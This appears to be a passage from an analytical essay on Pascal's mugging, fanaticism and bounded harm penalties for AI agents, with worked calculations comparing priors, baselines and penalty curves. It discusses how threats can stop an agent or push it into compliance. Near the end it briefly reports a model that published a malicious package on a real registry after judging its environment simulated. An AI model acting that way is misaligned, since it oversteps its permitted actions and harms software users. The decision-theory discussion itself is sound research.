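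The threat exploits a common way of assigning prior probabilities, the complexity prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely, but a short description can specify an enormous population. In *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the stranger offers to save people instead. If the offer is to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, the prior may make it improbable enough to offset its size, because a full description of a world containing such a stranger could easily take more than 332 bits, which corresponds to a probability of one in a googol. For a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long to have the same effect, but a short program can calculate a googolplex.

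Yudkowsky regrets that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for charitable appeals with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. He thinks ordinary reasoning can handle populations of up to about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. R is therefore not a mugging in his sense, although it still dominates an expected total.

Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, presents a version with smaller numbers. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected net gain is 99 days, so he hands over the wallet. Baumann (2009) objects that Pascal commits to a probability before he hears the offer, which lets the mugger choose a reward large enough to make the offer attractive. Pascal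 could avoid this by lowering the probability as the promised reward grows, but he would need to decide how fast to lower it.

Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two cases. In the first, a stranger offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by casting a spell. In the second, a warlord will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Both outcomes are very unlikely, but only the spell, if it worked, would overturn our understanding of how the world works.

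An agent might fear a small chance of harming a vast population for a far-fetched reason, such as an anonymous message claiming that publishing an update will set off a distant catastrophe. It might also have a more realistic reason, such as a fault in a widely copied library that could survive in software future generations depend on. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) constructs a Pascal's mugging of the more realistic kind from plausible facts about how everyday actions might affect humanity's future. Teaching the agent to dismiss far-fetched threats wouldn't protect it from that version.

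### Threats and the baseline

The baseline determines whether a mugger can make a penalised agent act or can only stop it from acting. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Suppose a mugger threatens to harm 10¹⁵ people unless the agent hands over money. The harm would also follow if the agent did nothing, so refusing adds nothing to the penalty and the threat gives the agent no reason to pay.

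The mugger could instead threaten to harm the same people if the agent publishes an update. The harm would then follow from publishing but not from doing nothing. If the agent gives the threat a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and μ is 0.001, the penalty for publishing is 1,000 points, so the agent stops work.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on, gives less protection against threats. Nobody would threaten an AI that was never running, so the baseline doesn't include the harm that follows a refusal, and that harm counts against the agent. An agent that tries to minimise harm without using a baseline is equally exposed.

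| What the agent compares its action with | "Pay, or I'll harm them" | "Publish, and I'll harm them" |
|---|---|---|
| doing nothing at this step | no effect | can stop the agent |
| a world where nobody turned it on | can make it pay | can stop the agent |
| no baseline | can make it pay | can stop the agent |

For a software maintenance agent, the stepwise baseline fails less dangerously. A person can restart an agent that a false threat has stopped, whereas an agent that obeys threats may do whatever the mugger wants. The choice is harder if stopping is dangerous, for example if the agent runs a hospital's computers.

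### Infinite penalties

A complexity prior can prevent an agent from calculating an expected penalty, even without a mugger. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2007) considers priors that give some probability to every computable environment that fits the agent's observations. It shows that, under these priors, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to agents that act repeatedly. If there is no computable limit on how bad outcomes can get, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or minus infinity.

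In terms of harm, the proof works as follows:

1. Put all computer programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces before halting. No computable function stays above B(n) forever.
2. For each program that produces one of these record numbers, construct an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then does at least that much harm.
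3. The prior gives each of these environments at least some minimum probability that a program could calculate from its description. One divided by this minimum therefore grows no faster than a computable function.
4. B(n) exceeds that function infinitely often. In each of those cases, the harm multiplied by its probability is at least 1, so the expected harm has no finite value.

More evidence doesn't help, because the construction uses only environments that fit all the evidence so far.

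De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which he says may be the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. A penalty on harm to real people doesn't meet this assumption, though he thinks the argument may extend to other utility functions. His suggested solutions include using a smaller set of hypotheses or an uncomputable utility function, but he says the simplest may be to use a bounded utility function.

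*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gets boundedness from a different assumption, continuity. It generalises AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, to work with any continuous utility function, meaning one for which a long enough initial part of a history nearly settles the history's value. Because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a standard theorem implies that every continuous real-valued utility function is bounded. A utility function based on an unlimited headcount is therefore outside the class the paper considers.

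If de Blanc's reasoning extends to penalties on real harm, the effect depends on the baseline. With a stepwise baseline, doing nothing has a penalty of zero and every other action has an infinite penalty, so the agent does nothing. Without a baseline, every option has infinite expected harm. An action that is also certain to harm 100 people then has the same expected total as one that isn't, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to spare them.

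A designer could try to break such ties with stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of exceeding each level of harm and doesn't need a finite expected value. *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows that stochastic dominance can conflict with another plausible principle, separability, which is the principle that uncertainty about events in distant places shouldn't affect our choices if we can't affect those events.

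The example can be adapted to two updates used in Europe and Asia. Someone flips a dime until it lands heads, on flip n, and flips a penny once. Update 1 harms 2ⁿ users in each region. Update 2 harms one user in one region and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 in the other, and the penny decides which region is which. Each region then faces these prospects:

| Probability | Users harmed in the region by update 1 | Users harmed in the region by update 2 |
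|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 7 |
| and so on | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ − 1 |

Update 2 has better prospects in each region separately, so an agent that follows both principles should prefer it overall. But the total harm across the two regions is 2ⁿ⁺¹ under both updates, however the coins land. If separate agents managed the two regions, each would make a small sacrifice to switch from update 1 to update 2, and their sacrifices would not reduce the total harm.

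This can't happen if the expected harm in each region is finite. The designer could ensure that by capping the number of people harmed, but a high enough cap would still let remote possibilities dominate the penalty.

### The leverage prior

Another approach changes the probabilities instead of the penalty. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* quotes a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson that situations in which many people get hurt should have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky develops this into the argument that only a few people can be mainly responsible for the fate of N others, so the chance that a randomly chosen agent is one of them should be at most about 100/N. A leverage prior therefore makes the probability of being able to affect N people inversely proportional to N.

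If the chance of harming at least x people is 1/x, which is the earlier power law with α = 1, each tenfold range of x adds about 2.3 to the expected number of people harmed. Capping the number harmed at M again gives an expected total of 1 + ln M.

| Cap on the number of people harmed | Expected total |
|---|---|
| eight billion | 24 |
| 10¹⁵ | 36 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 185 |
| a googolplex | 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

The cap matters much less than it does for tails as heavy as those measured for data breaches. Raising the cap from eight billion to 10¹⁵ increases the expected total by only about half. But the total still grows without limit as the cap rises, so Yudkowsky proposes combining the leverage prior with a complexity prior. Each hypothesis then contributes roughly its complexity weight to the expected total, and those weights add up to a finite number. This avoids de Blanc's result because the probabilities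 can fall below any minimum a program could calculate in advance.

Under a leverage prior, the expected number of victims depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number a mugger names. The prior probability of being able to harm 10¹⁵ people is about one in 10¹⁵. To reach the one-in-a-billion probability in R, the agent needs evidence that is a million times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Q starts at one in a million, so to reach 1% the agent needs evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the danger is real. These ratios match the expected totals for R and Q. A threat with no evidence behind it adds only about one expected victim, but an agent with good evidence for R would still harm 100 people to avoid it.

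Yudkowsky's main objection is that such an agent could never receive enough evidence to believe that it had enormous influence. In his story, the mugger opens a blazing portal in the sky, but the agent still refuses to believe that it can save a googolplex people. It would need about a googol bits of evidence to believe this, and a human brain receives perhaps a million bits a second. The agent would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted all the data if the theory implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

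Yudkowsky's partial reply is that ordinary evidence can convince the agent when the population is no larger than about 10⁸⁰. He puts the prior probability of being one of the few people who can affect a future that large at around 10⁻⁶⁸, but overcoming it takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides more than that. For much larger populations, the agent can act sensibly without being convinced. If the portal is a billion times more likely to appear when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the expected benefit of paying to about a billion lives, so the agent pays. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious because the agent still regards the offer as almost certainly false. He would rather question the original probability, but he only partly specifies how, and he calls the whole problem "wide-open".

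*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that, under this prior, the probability that people today can do anything about global warming might start at one in trillions, because the result will affect so many people. This is a weaker objection than the one about a googolplex, since about 40 bits of evidence can overcome odds of a trillion to one. An infinite universe, where everybody could affect a huge number of people, is a harder case. Yudkowsky's argument applies only if the number of people is finite.

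The same work gives a reason not to make the probability fall faster than the stakes rise. An agent with such a prior might refuse a single demand for $20 but agree to 2,000 demands for a cent each, because each comes with a smaller and more believable promise. If the probability falls exactly in proportion to the stakes, splitting the demand makes no difference.

An AI agent may not resemble a randomly chosen person. An agent that maintains a package that thousands of others rely on has unusual influence, so the designer should choose a prior under which records of those dependencies count as evidence. If many copies of the agent make the same decision, their combined influence may be even greater.

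### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, show that making the probability inversely proportional to the reward may not be enough. In their example, Pascal assigns a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000,000x that a mugger can deliver x days of bliss, and a probability of 1/2ˣ that the mugger will promise that many. The expected reward is then tiny. But the mugger brings friends, so that whenever he would have promised x days, 2ˣ others silently promise the same. Each possible value of x now adds close to a millionth of a day to the expected reward. Since there are infinitely many such values, the sum is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by any fixed number. Pascal can make it finite by choosing probabilities that fall exponentially, but he admits that he has no independent reason to do so.

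Hiller and Hasan's solution is to consider what might happen if Pascal refuses. Another stranger might reward him for refusing, which is just as likely as the mugger keeping his word. The mugger mentions only one of these remote possibilities, but they cancel out once Pascal considers both.

They also argue that the mugging is evidence against the mugger's claim, since someone with such powers would have little reason to steal a wallet. Yudkowsky doubts that the possibilities could cancel exactly. If publishing an update and withholding it each had about a one-in-a-billion chance of harming 10¹⁵ people, a 1% difference between those chances would mean a difference of 10,000 expected victims, a hundred times as many as P. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to think that the remote possibilities favour one side. This reply is convincing for magic but not for known mechanisms.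 They accept, for example, that driving a car is more likely to worsen climate change than to reduce it, so that risk doesn't cancel out. A software fault that could spread between machines is closer to the driving example than to the mugging, because it would cause harm through a known mechanism.

This solution doesn't work for many side-effect penalties, even in cases involving magic, because they count harms but not gains. Suppose publishing an update has a one-in-a-billion chance of harming 10¹⁵ people and an equal chance of saving 10¹⁵ people who would otherwise be harmed. A stepwise penalty that gives no credit for gains counts the first possibility as a million expected victims and the second as zero.

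The designer could restore the balance by giving credit for preventing harm. However, the agent could then harm people for a tiny chance of saving many more. The limit on the task score wouldn't prevent this, because the credit would reduce R instead of increasing u.

### What averaging changes

An expected-average penalty takes away the mugger's reason to name a larger population. If each victim loses the same amount, the average can't exceed one person's loss, so a possibility with probability p can add at most p times that loss to the penalty. Suppose eight billion people exist unless R goes wrong, in which case 10¹⁵ exist and all of them are harmed. The table compares this with a case where the agent is certain that 10¹⁵ people exist whatever happens. The averages are in units of one person's loss.

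| Action | Expected total | Expected average if N is normally eight billion | Expected average if N is always 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Q | 10,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| R | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

In the first case, the averaging agent prefers R to P, and still would if R could harm a googolplex people in a population of that size. In the second case, it ranks the actions as a total penalty does, because the population is the same in every state. A mugger therefore gains nothing by inventing more people when the agent averages, but the agent may still accept guaranteed harm to avoid a small chance of harming a large population that it already believes exists.

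Averaging gives no protection if the harm to one individual has no limit. Bostrom's mugger offers all 1,000 quadrillion days to Pascal, so the offer doesn't depend on a large population. Suppose a package has 100 users and the agent can either make each of them lose an hour or take a one-in-a-billion chance that one user loses 10¹⁵ hours. The expected average loss is 1 hour for the first option and 10,000 hours for the second, so the agent chooses the certain loss.

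For human users, lifespan limits how many hours each person can lose. Eighty years is about 700,000 hours, and capping each loss there would reduce the expected average loss from the risky option to less than 0.00001 hours. But there is no such limit if the penalty measures suffering on an open-ended scale or counts simulated minds that could run indefinitely. The designer would then have to set a maximum loss per individual, or use a measure that already has one, such as whether each user's program still works.

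## Penalties with an upper limit

A maximum loss per individual doesn't limit the number of individuals, so a total penalty can still grow without end. A bounded penalty approaches a fixed maximum however many agents an action harms. If K people each suffer the same harm, a simple version is

R = K/(K + c)

where c is a positive number that the designer chooses. The penalty is 0.5 when K equals c, 0.9 when K is nine times c and 0.99 when K is 99 times c. With c = 1,000, the first thousand victims add 0.5, the next thousand add 0.17, and all the victims after the first million together add less than 0.001. So c sets the scale at which further victims stop mattering.

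Average harm with a fixed background population of B has exactly this form, with c = B. The difference is that a designer who sets c directly knows what it is, and nobody can change it by opening idle accounts. But a fixed c doesn't remove every fault of averaging. If the penalty applies to the hours that Ann and Bob lose between them, the agent still chooses the option that is worse for Bob and no better for Ann whenever c is below 40 hours. (Most of the works cited below discuss benefits. The versions about harm and the calculations about penalties don't come from them.)

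### Choosing the scale

With c = 1,000, the penalty is about 0.091 for action P (100 people harmed for certain) and 0.010 for Q (a 1% chance of harming a million). The agent therefore prefers Q, although Q harms a hundred times as many people in expectation.

When c rises above 10,000, the agent switches to preferring P to Q, and above about 100 billion it also prefers P to R (a one-in-a-billion chance of harming 10¹⁵). Between those values, it avoids Q but still prefers R to P, which is probably what most designers want.

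The designer also has to adjust the weight μ in the general form U = u − μR. Suppose the task score u can't exceed 1 point and the designer wants the penalty for the first victim to be about 0.001 points. With c = 1,000, μ has to be 1. The penalty for harming everyone alive is then slightly less than one point, so a perfectly completed task would outweigh it. With c = 1 million, μ has to be 1,000, and no task can outweigh a disaster that is sure to happen. But if the disaster's probability is below one in 1,000, the expected penalty is still less than one point, however many people it would harm.

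A designer who puts an upper limit on R therefore loses the protection that Armstrong and Levinstein got from leaving it unlimited, and has to rely on a large μ instead. The agent will then always accept a 1/μ chance of catastrophe in exchange for a perfect score.

### Gambling with harm

Like average harm with a fixed background, the penalty K/(K + c) is concave, so an agent that minimises its expected value seeks risk. With c = 1,000, the agent prefers an even chance of harming 2,000 people or nobody (expected penalty 0.33) to harming 1,000 for certain (penalty 0.5).

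This matters most for catastrophes, because the penalty curve is nearly flat there. Suppose an agent has to shut down a failing network and has two ways to do it. The first will harm a million people. The second has a 0.2% chance of harming nobody and a 99.8% chance of harming a billion. The expected penalties are 0.999 and 0.998, so the agent chooses the second, although its expected harm is 998 times greater.

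If the agent incurs the penalty separately for each action, it also has a reason to do all its damage at once. Ten releases that each harm 1,000 users incur a total penalty of 5, while one release that harms 10,000 incurs 0.91. This discourages staged releases, which are one of the better ways to limit reach. If the designer instead applies the curve to the agent's cumulative harm, an agent that has already harmed a million people can harm more with almost no added penalty, much like the agent in Krakovna and colleagues' example that gets no further penalty after breaking its first vase.

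### Other curves

The table compares K/(K + c) with three alternatives, using c = 1,000 throughout.

| Penalty | Upper limit | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/(K + c) | 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 10⁻⁹ |
| logarithmic: ln(1 + K/c) | none | 0.095 | 0.069 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| S-shaped: K²/(K² + c²) | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| hard cap: K/c or 1, whichever is smaller | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ |

A logarithmic penalty flattens but never stops rising. It has a finite expected value under any power law, including those with an infinite expected number of victims. But it is fanatical, because a one-in-a-billion chance gets a higher penalty than P once the number of victims exceeds about 10 to the power of 41 million, and a mugger can easily name a larger number, such as a googolplex. The agent also seeks risk.

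An S-shaped penalty rises slowly at first, then steepens and levels off. With this formula, the agent avoids risk while the possible numbers of victims stay below about 0.58c and seeks it above that. It slightly prefers P to Q here. This curve suits a designer who particularly wants to prevent medium-sized accidents, but it penalizes small harms very little. Harming 100 people in one action adds a penalty of 0.0099, while harming them in 100 separate actions adds a total of only 0.0001.

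A hard cap ranks actions by expected total harm as long as no outcome exceeds the cap, and adds no penalty for victims beyond it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers a similar rule that treats all outcomes at least as bad as a trillion long, miserable lives as equally bad. He doesn't find it plausible. If an agent is certain to reach the cap, the hard cap gives it no reason to spare anyone else, whereas K/(K + c) always gives it at least a slight reason.

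### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Could a better curve avoid all of these problems? Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. In terms of harm, they are:

- **Recklessness:** another name for fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** sometimes refusing a slightly higher probability of harm even though it would mean vastly fewer victims.
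- **Intransitivity:** ranking A as worse than B and B as worse than C, but not A as worse than C.

The reason is a chain like the one from P to R. It starts with one person certain to be harmed, and each step multiplies the number of victims by ten and cuts the probability of harm by 0.1%. The last column gives the penalty with c = 1,000.

| Changes | People harmed | Probability | Bounded penalty |
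|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.70% | 0.499 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.50% | 0.985 |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.40% | 0.9930 |
| 7 | 10 million | 99.30% | 0.9929 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | below 10⁻²¹ |

If every change made the action worse, the last action would be worse than the first. Under the bounded penalty, the seventh change counts as an improvement, which avoids this conclusion but means the agent would accept nine million more victims to reduce the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. Raising c only makes this happen at a larger number of victims, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ when c is eight billion.

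A rule that follows expected value is timid about harm exactly when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such a limit exists, since each further year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before. They also find timidity about harm especially implausible because it leads to extreme risk-seeking.

But they find recklessness troubling too. Anyone who accepts it must either reject a very weak dominance principle or accept that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible outcomes. With a few further assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. These results don't depend on expected utility theory, so a designer can't avoid them just by abandoning that theory.

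*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can sometimes violate formal decision theory without being irrational. This may be reasonable for a person, but an agent that calculates a penalty for every action needs a rule for when to stop relying on the calculation and what to do instead.

### Does a bounded penalty face Wilkinson's objections?

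*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that fanaticism is counterintuitive but that every way of avoiding it is worse. Its first argument is a chain of trades like the one above. The argument applies to any bounded penalty, but Wilkinson admits that someone might consider rejecting one of the trades a minor drawback.

His next argument uses scale independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every amount at stake is multiplied by the same number. A bounded penalty violates this. With c = 1,000, the agent prefers harming one person for certain to a 1% chance of harming 1,000. But when the numbers of people are multiplied by 1,000, it prefers a 1% chance of harming 1,000,000 to harming 1,000 for certain.

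Wilkinson defends the principle by arguing that moral value, unlike money, can't become worth less per unit as the amount grows. A designer can reply that a penalty isn't a measure of moral value, but the practical danger remains. Engineers who tested the agent on packages with a few hundred users would see it avoid gambles, and might wrongly expect it to do the same when millions of people were at risk.

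#### Ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's third argument adapts an old objection to average utilitarianism. Whether adding a person raises the average depends on how well off everyone else is, including the ancient Egyptians. It seems absurd that someone should have to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have a child. Wilkinson points out that limits on value create a similar problem, because past events affect how close the world is to the limit.

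A serious objection to a bounded penalty on all the harm in the world is that an agent may barely count new harm if it believes a lot has already happened. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that an unrelated fault has already broken a million programs. It must choose between an update that will break 100 more programs if the fault is real and one that will break a single program if it isn't. With c = 1,000, the agent publishes the first update, accepting a 99.9% chance of breaking 100 programs to avoid a 0.1% chance of breaking one. It does so because 100 more broken programs add almost nothing to the penalty when a million are already broken.

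A side-effect penalty can avoid this by subtracting the baseline before applying the curve. If K counts only the programs that the agent's own action breaks, the million other programs and the ancient Egyptians no longer affect the penalty, and the agent publishes the second update.

However, an agent that considers only the harm it adds can make the overall prospects worse. A construction in Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) can be adapted to show this. Suppose the agent can either harm 1,000 people for certain or take a 10% chance of harming 11,000. With c = 1,000, it takes the gamble. Suppose there is also a fault that the agent can't influence. The fault harms nobody if the gamble would go wrong. Otherwise it harms a multiple of 1,000 people, from 1,000 to 10,000, each with an overall probability of 9%.

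| Total harmed by the agent and the fault | If the agent harms 1,000 for certain | If the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| each multiple of 1,000 from 2,000 to 10,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 11,000 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble is now worse by stochastic dominance, since it moves one percentage point of probability from the smallest total to the largest. The agent still gambles because it ignores the fault. The example depends on an unusual correlation between the fault and the gamble, so for a software agent this problem seems much less serious than letting past harm excuse new harm.

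Russell also discusses a curve that avoids the Egyptian problem without subtracting a baseline. The corresponding penalty for harm is 1 − 2^(−K/c), which is the relative reachability penalty from the software example when c = 1. Existing harm shrinks the differences in penalty between the agent's options by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking by penalty, but it does make the penalty matter less relative to the task score. With c = 1,000, 10,000 existing victims make new harm count about a thousandth as much as it would with none.

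This curve also stays bounded only if the penalty ignores gains. If the penalty gave credit for preventing harm, saving 10,000 people would earn 1,023 points, while the largest possible penalty is one point. Russell proves more generally that, under several plausible assumptions, a rule whose verdicts don't depend on unaffected past events must be fanatical about gains, losses or both.

#### The Indus Valley

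Wilkinson's last argument is about rules that aren't fanatical but ignore past events whenever those events are known. Suppose such a rule doesn't rank a risky option above a safe one. If someone is uncertain enough about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, adding that uncertainty to both options can make the risky one better by stochastic dominance. Yet the person knows that the risky option would no longer be better if they learned what happened, whatever it was. It seems irrational to need the research to reach a conclusion they already know it would lead to.

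The uncertainty has to be very large. In one version, it follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose scale is at least the certain amount divided by the small probability. For 100 people and a one-in-a-billion chance, the scale is at least 100 billion people.

Neither version of the bounded penalty has this problem. If the curve applies to all harm, the agent is maximising a bounded expected utility, and Russell notes that such agents never prefer one option when they would prefer another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be. If the curve applies only to added harm, learning about the Indus Valley doesn't affect the agent's choices, but the agent ignores stochastic dominance in total harm, as in the table above.

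### Russell and Tarsney on both sides

Russell doubts both Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas because the general principles that make these arguments attractive conflict with fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas rely on separability, which conflicts with stochastic dominance in the two-region case. Separability is consistent if it applies only to prospects with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version supports fanaticism. But Russell asks what would justify the restricted version without also justifying the general one.

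Wilkinson relies on the principle that one option isn't better than another now if it wouldn't be better after anything you might learn. Russell shows that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. A fanatic must accept that some gamble X is better than each of its possible outcomes. Suppose a second, independent gamble Y has slightly better outcomes than X, but none as good as having X still to play. Y is better than X by stochastic dominance, but Y would not be better once you learned its result, whatever that was, so the principle implies that Y isn't better now.

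Russell concludes that all the consistent views are strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. This makes bounded rules seem a less arbitrary departure from a tidy theory, since they can keep some general principles that fanatics have to restrict.

One of Russell's models gives near and far events separate limits and adds the two results. A designer could do this for regions, so that harm in Asia never affects the penalty for harm in Europe. But with c = 1,000 for each region, the total penalty is 1 for harming 1,000 people in each region and 0.999 for harming a million people in just one, so the agent would prefer to harm the million.

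Tarsney objects that bounded rules don't fully avoid fanaticism. Real choices usually change a probability that is already substantial, whereas most discussions compare a certainty with a tiny chance. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's existing chance of winning. Suppose a disaster that will harm a billion people is already 99.9999% likely. An agent that applies the penalty K/(K + 1,000) to all harm would harm another 100,000 people for certain to keep the disaster from becoming inevitable. The extra harm adds almost nothing to the penalty if the disaster happens, which it probably will. An agent that minimised the expected number of victims would refuse, since the change in probability prevents only 1,000 expected victims.

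Applying the curve only to added harm prevents this, but Tarsney's proof shows that an agent that scores each choice separately can then do more harm in total. Suppose a computer will pick one random number from 1 to 1,000. For each of 1,000 numbered releases, the agent can either break one program for certain or break 1,001 if the computer picks that release's number. The certain harm has a penalty of 0.001 and the gamble has an expected penalty of 0.0005, so the agent gambles every time. Exactly one gamble goes wrong, and 1,001 programs break instead of 1,000.

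Tarsney proves that no rule can avoid both fanaticism and its opposite if its preferences contain no cycles, it prefers a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain, and every outcome could be better or worse. He recommends letting a rule leave some pairs of options unranked, which would avoid both. An agent must still act when it faces such a pair, so its designer would need to add a rule for those cases, such as asking a person.

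### A cap at the present population

A designer might answer much of this criticism by saying that a cap at eight billion people is a safety measure. It limits how far the agent may act on its own calculations and doesn't imply that victims beyond the cap don't matter. With a hard cap at the present population, the agent prefers R to P and P to Q, and doesn't gamble with the lives of people now alive.

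This is a good reply to the objection that suffering doesn't become less bad as it increases, but it doesn't address risk-seeking, because the agent behaves the same way whatever the designer's reasons were. Suppose an agent must choose how to store toxic waste. One method will certainly harm ten billion people over many centuries, and another has a 99% chance of harming 10¹⁵. If the penalty counts future people, the expected penalties are 1 and 0.99, so the agent chooses the second method. If it counts only people alive today, neither method carries a penalty and the agent picks the cheaper one.

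A separate cap for future people would stop harm to the living from using up the limit, but the agent would still choose the second method. Raising the cap to 10¹⁵ would correct that choice but bring back the original problem, because the agent would again harm 100 people for certain to avoid R.

The cap is therefore reasonable for an agent that maintains ordinary software, but much less so for one that handles waste or pathogens. The designer of the latter could have it rank its options by expected total, both with and without the cap, and ask a person whenever the two rankings differ. A mugger could exploit this to interrupt the agent but could not use it to make the agent obey.

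### How people and language models weigh numbers

Designers might look to people's preferences when choosing the shape of the penalty curve. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviews research on whether people would rather avoid one accident with many deaths or many small accidents with the same total. The review found more evidence against a special aversion to catastrophes than for it. This gives little support to a penalty that rises faster as the number of victims grows, but it doesn't show that people want an upper limit.

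It also does not show that a designer should copy people's attitudes. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on mock evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. If people overlook differences this large, their attitudes may not be a good guide to rare disasters.

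In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, including different numbers of people saved from terminal illness. They inferred a utility for each outcome from these choices and found that a logarithmic curve fitted these utilities well. On such a curve, going from 10 people saved to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

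A logarithmic curve has no upper limit, and this one describes lives saved. If a model followed it when taking risks, it would be cautious, preferring to save 1,000 people for certain over an even chance of saving 2,000 or nobody. If it applied the same curve to deaths, it would gamble, preferring an even chance of 2,000 deaths or none over 1,000 certain deaths. The fit therefore doesn't show how a model would choose between P and Q.

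Mazeika and colleagues reported that some models valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this finding depended on forcing the model to choose one option, because the results changed when the model could also give a neutral answer.

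## Ignoring small chances, averaging the worst cases and limiting the whole distribution

A bounded penalty changes how much each further victim counts, but a designer can instead count every victim in full and change how the agent treats probabilities. Rules of this kind are often called "robust", a word that statisticians and engineers use differently. Statisticians call an estimate robust if a few extreme values can't move it much, while engineers call a design robust if it holds up under the worst conditions. An agent whose rule is robust in the statistician's sense ignores a one-in-a-billion chance of harming 10¹⁵ people, whereas under a rule that is robust in the engineer's sense, that chance can determine the whole decision.

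The table applies both kinds of rule to actions P (harming 100 people for certain), Q (a 1% chance of harming a million) and R (a one-in-a-billion chance of harming 10¹⁵). (The calculations about agents, updates and these three actions don't come from the works cited below, most of which discuss money or accidents.)

| How the agent scores harm | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected total | 100 | 10,000 | 10⁶ | P |
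| median | 100 | 0 | 0 | Q or R |
| expected total, ignoring chances below one in a million | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | R |
| average of the worst 1% of cases | 100 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | P |
| worst possible case | 100 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ | P |

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and lists the thresholds that later writers chose. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within 24 hours, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever is at stake. He sets his own threshold at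 about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of getting tails 50 times in a row. Nicholas Smith holds only that we may ignore such chances, and that the threshold may differ between situations.

These thresholds lead to different decisions about R. An agent that used Buffon's or Condorcet's would ignore R, because its probability of one in a billion is below both. That probability is about two million times Monton's threshold, so an agent that used his would still harm 100 people to avoid R. Monton thinks each person can choose a threshold. Kosonen finds this less reasonable in ethics, where the question is which option is better, not what one person prefers. A designer who sets a threshold for risks to strangers faces this ethical question.

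Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes a cut-off of this kind for AI agents, to protect them from Pascal-style offers. It would work against a mugger who names ever larger numbers, as long as the probability the agent assigns to the mugger's claim stays below the cut-off. It works less well if the agent's probabilities are wrong. The model that published a malicious package on a real registry had persuaded itself that its environment was simulated. If it had put the chance that the systems were real below the cut-off, it would have ignored every possible victim.

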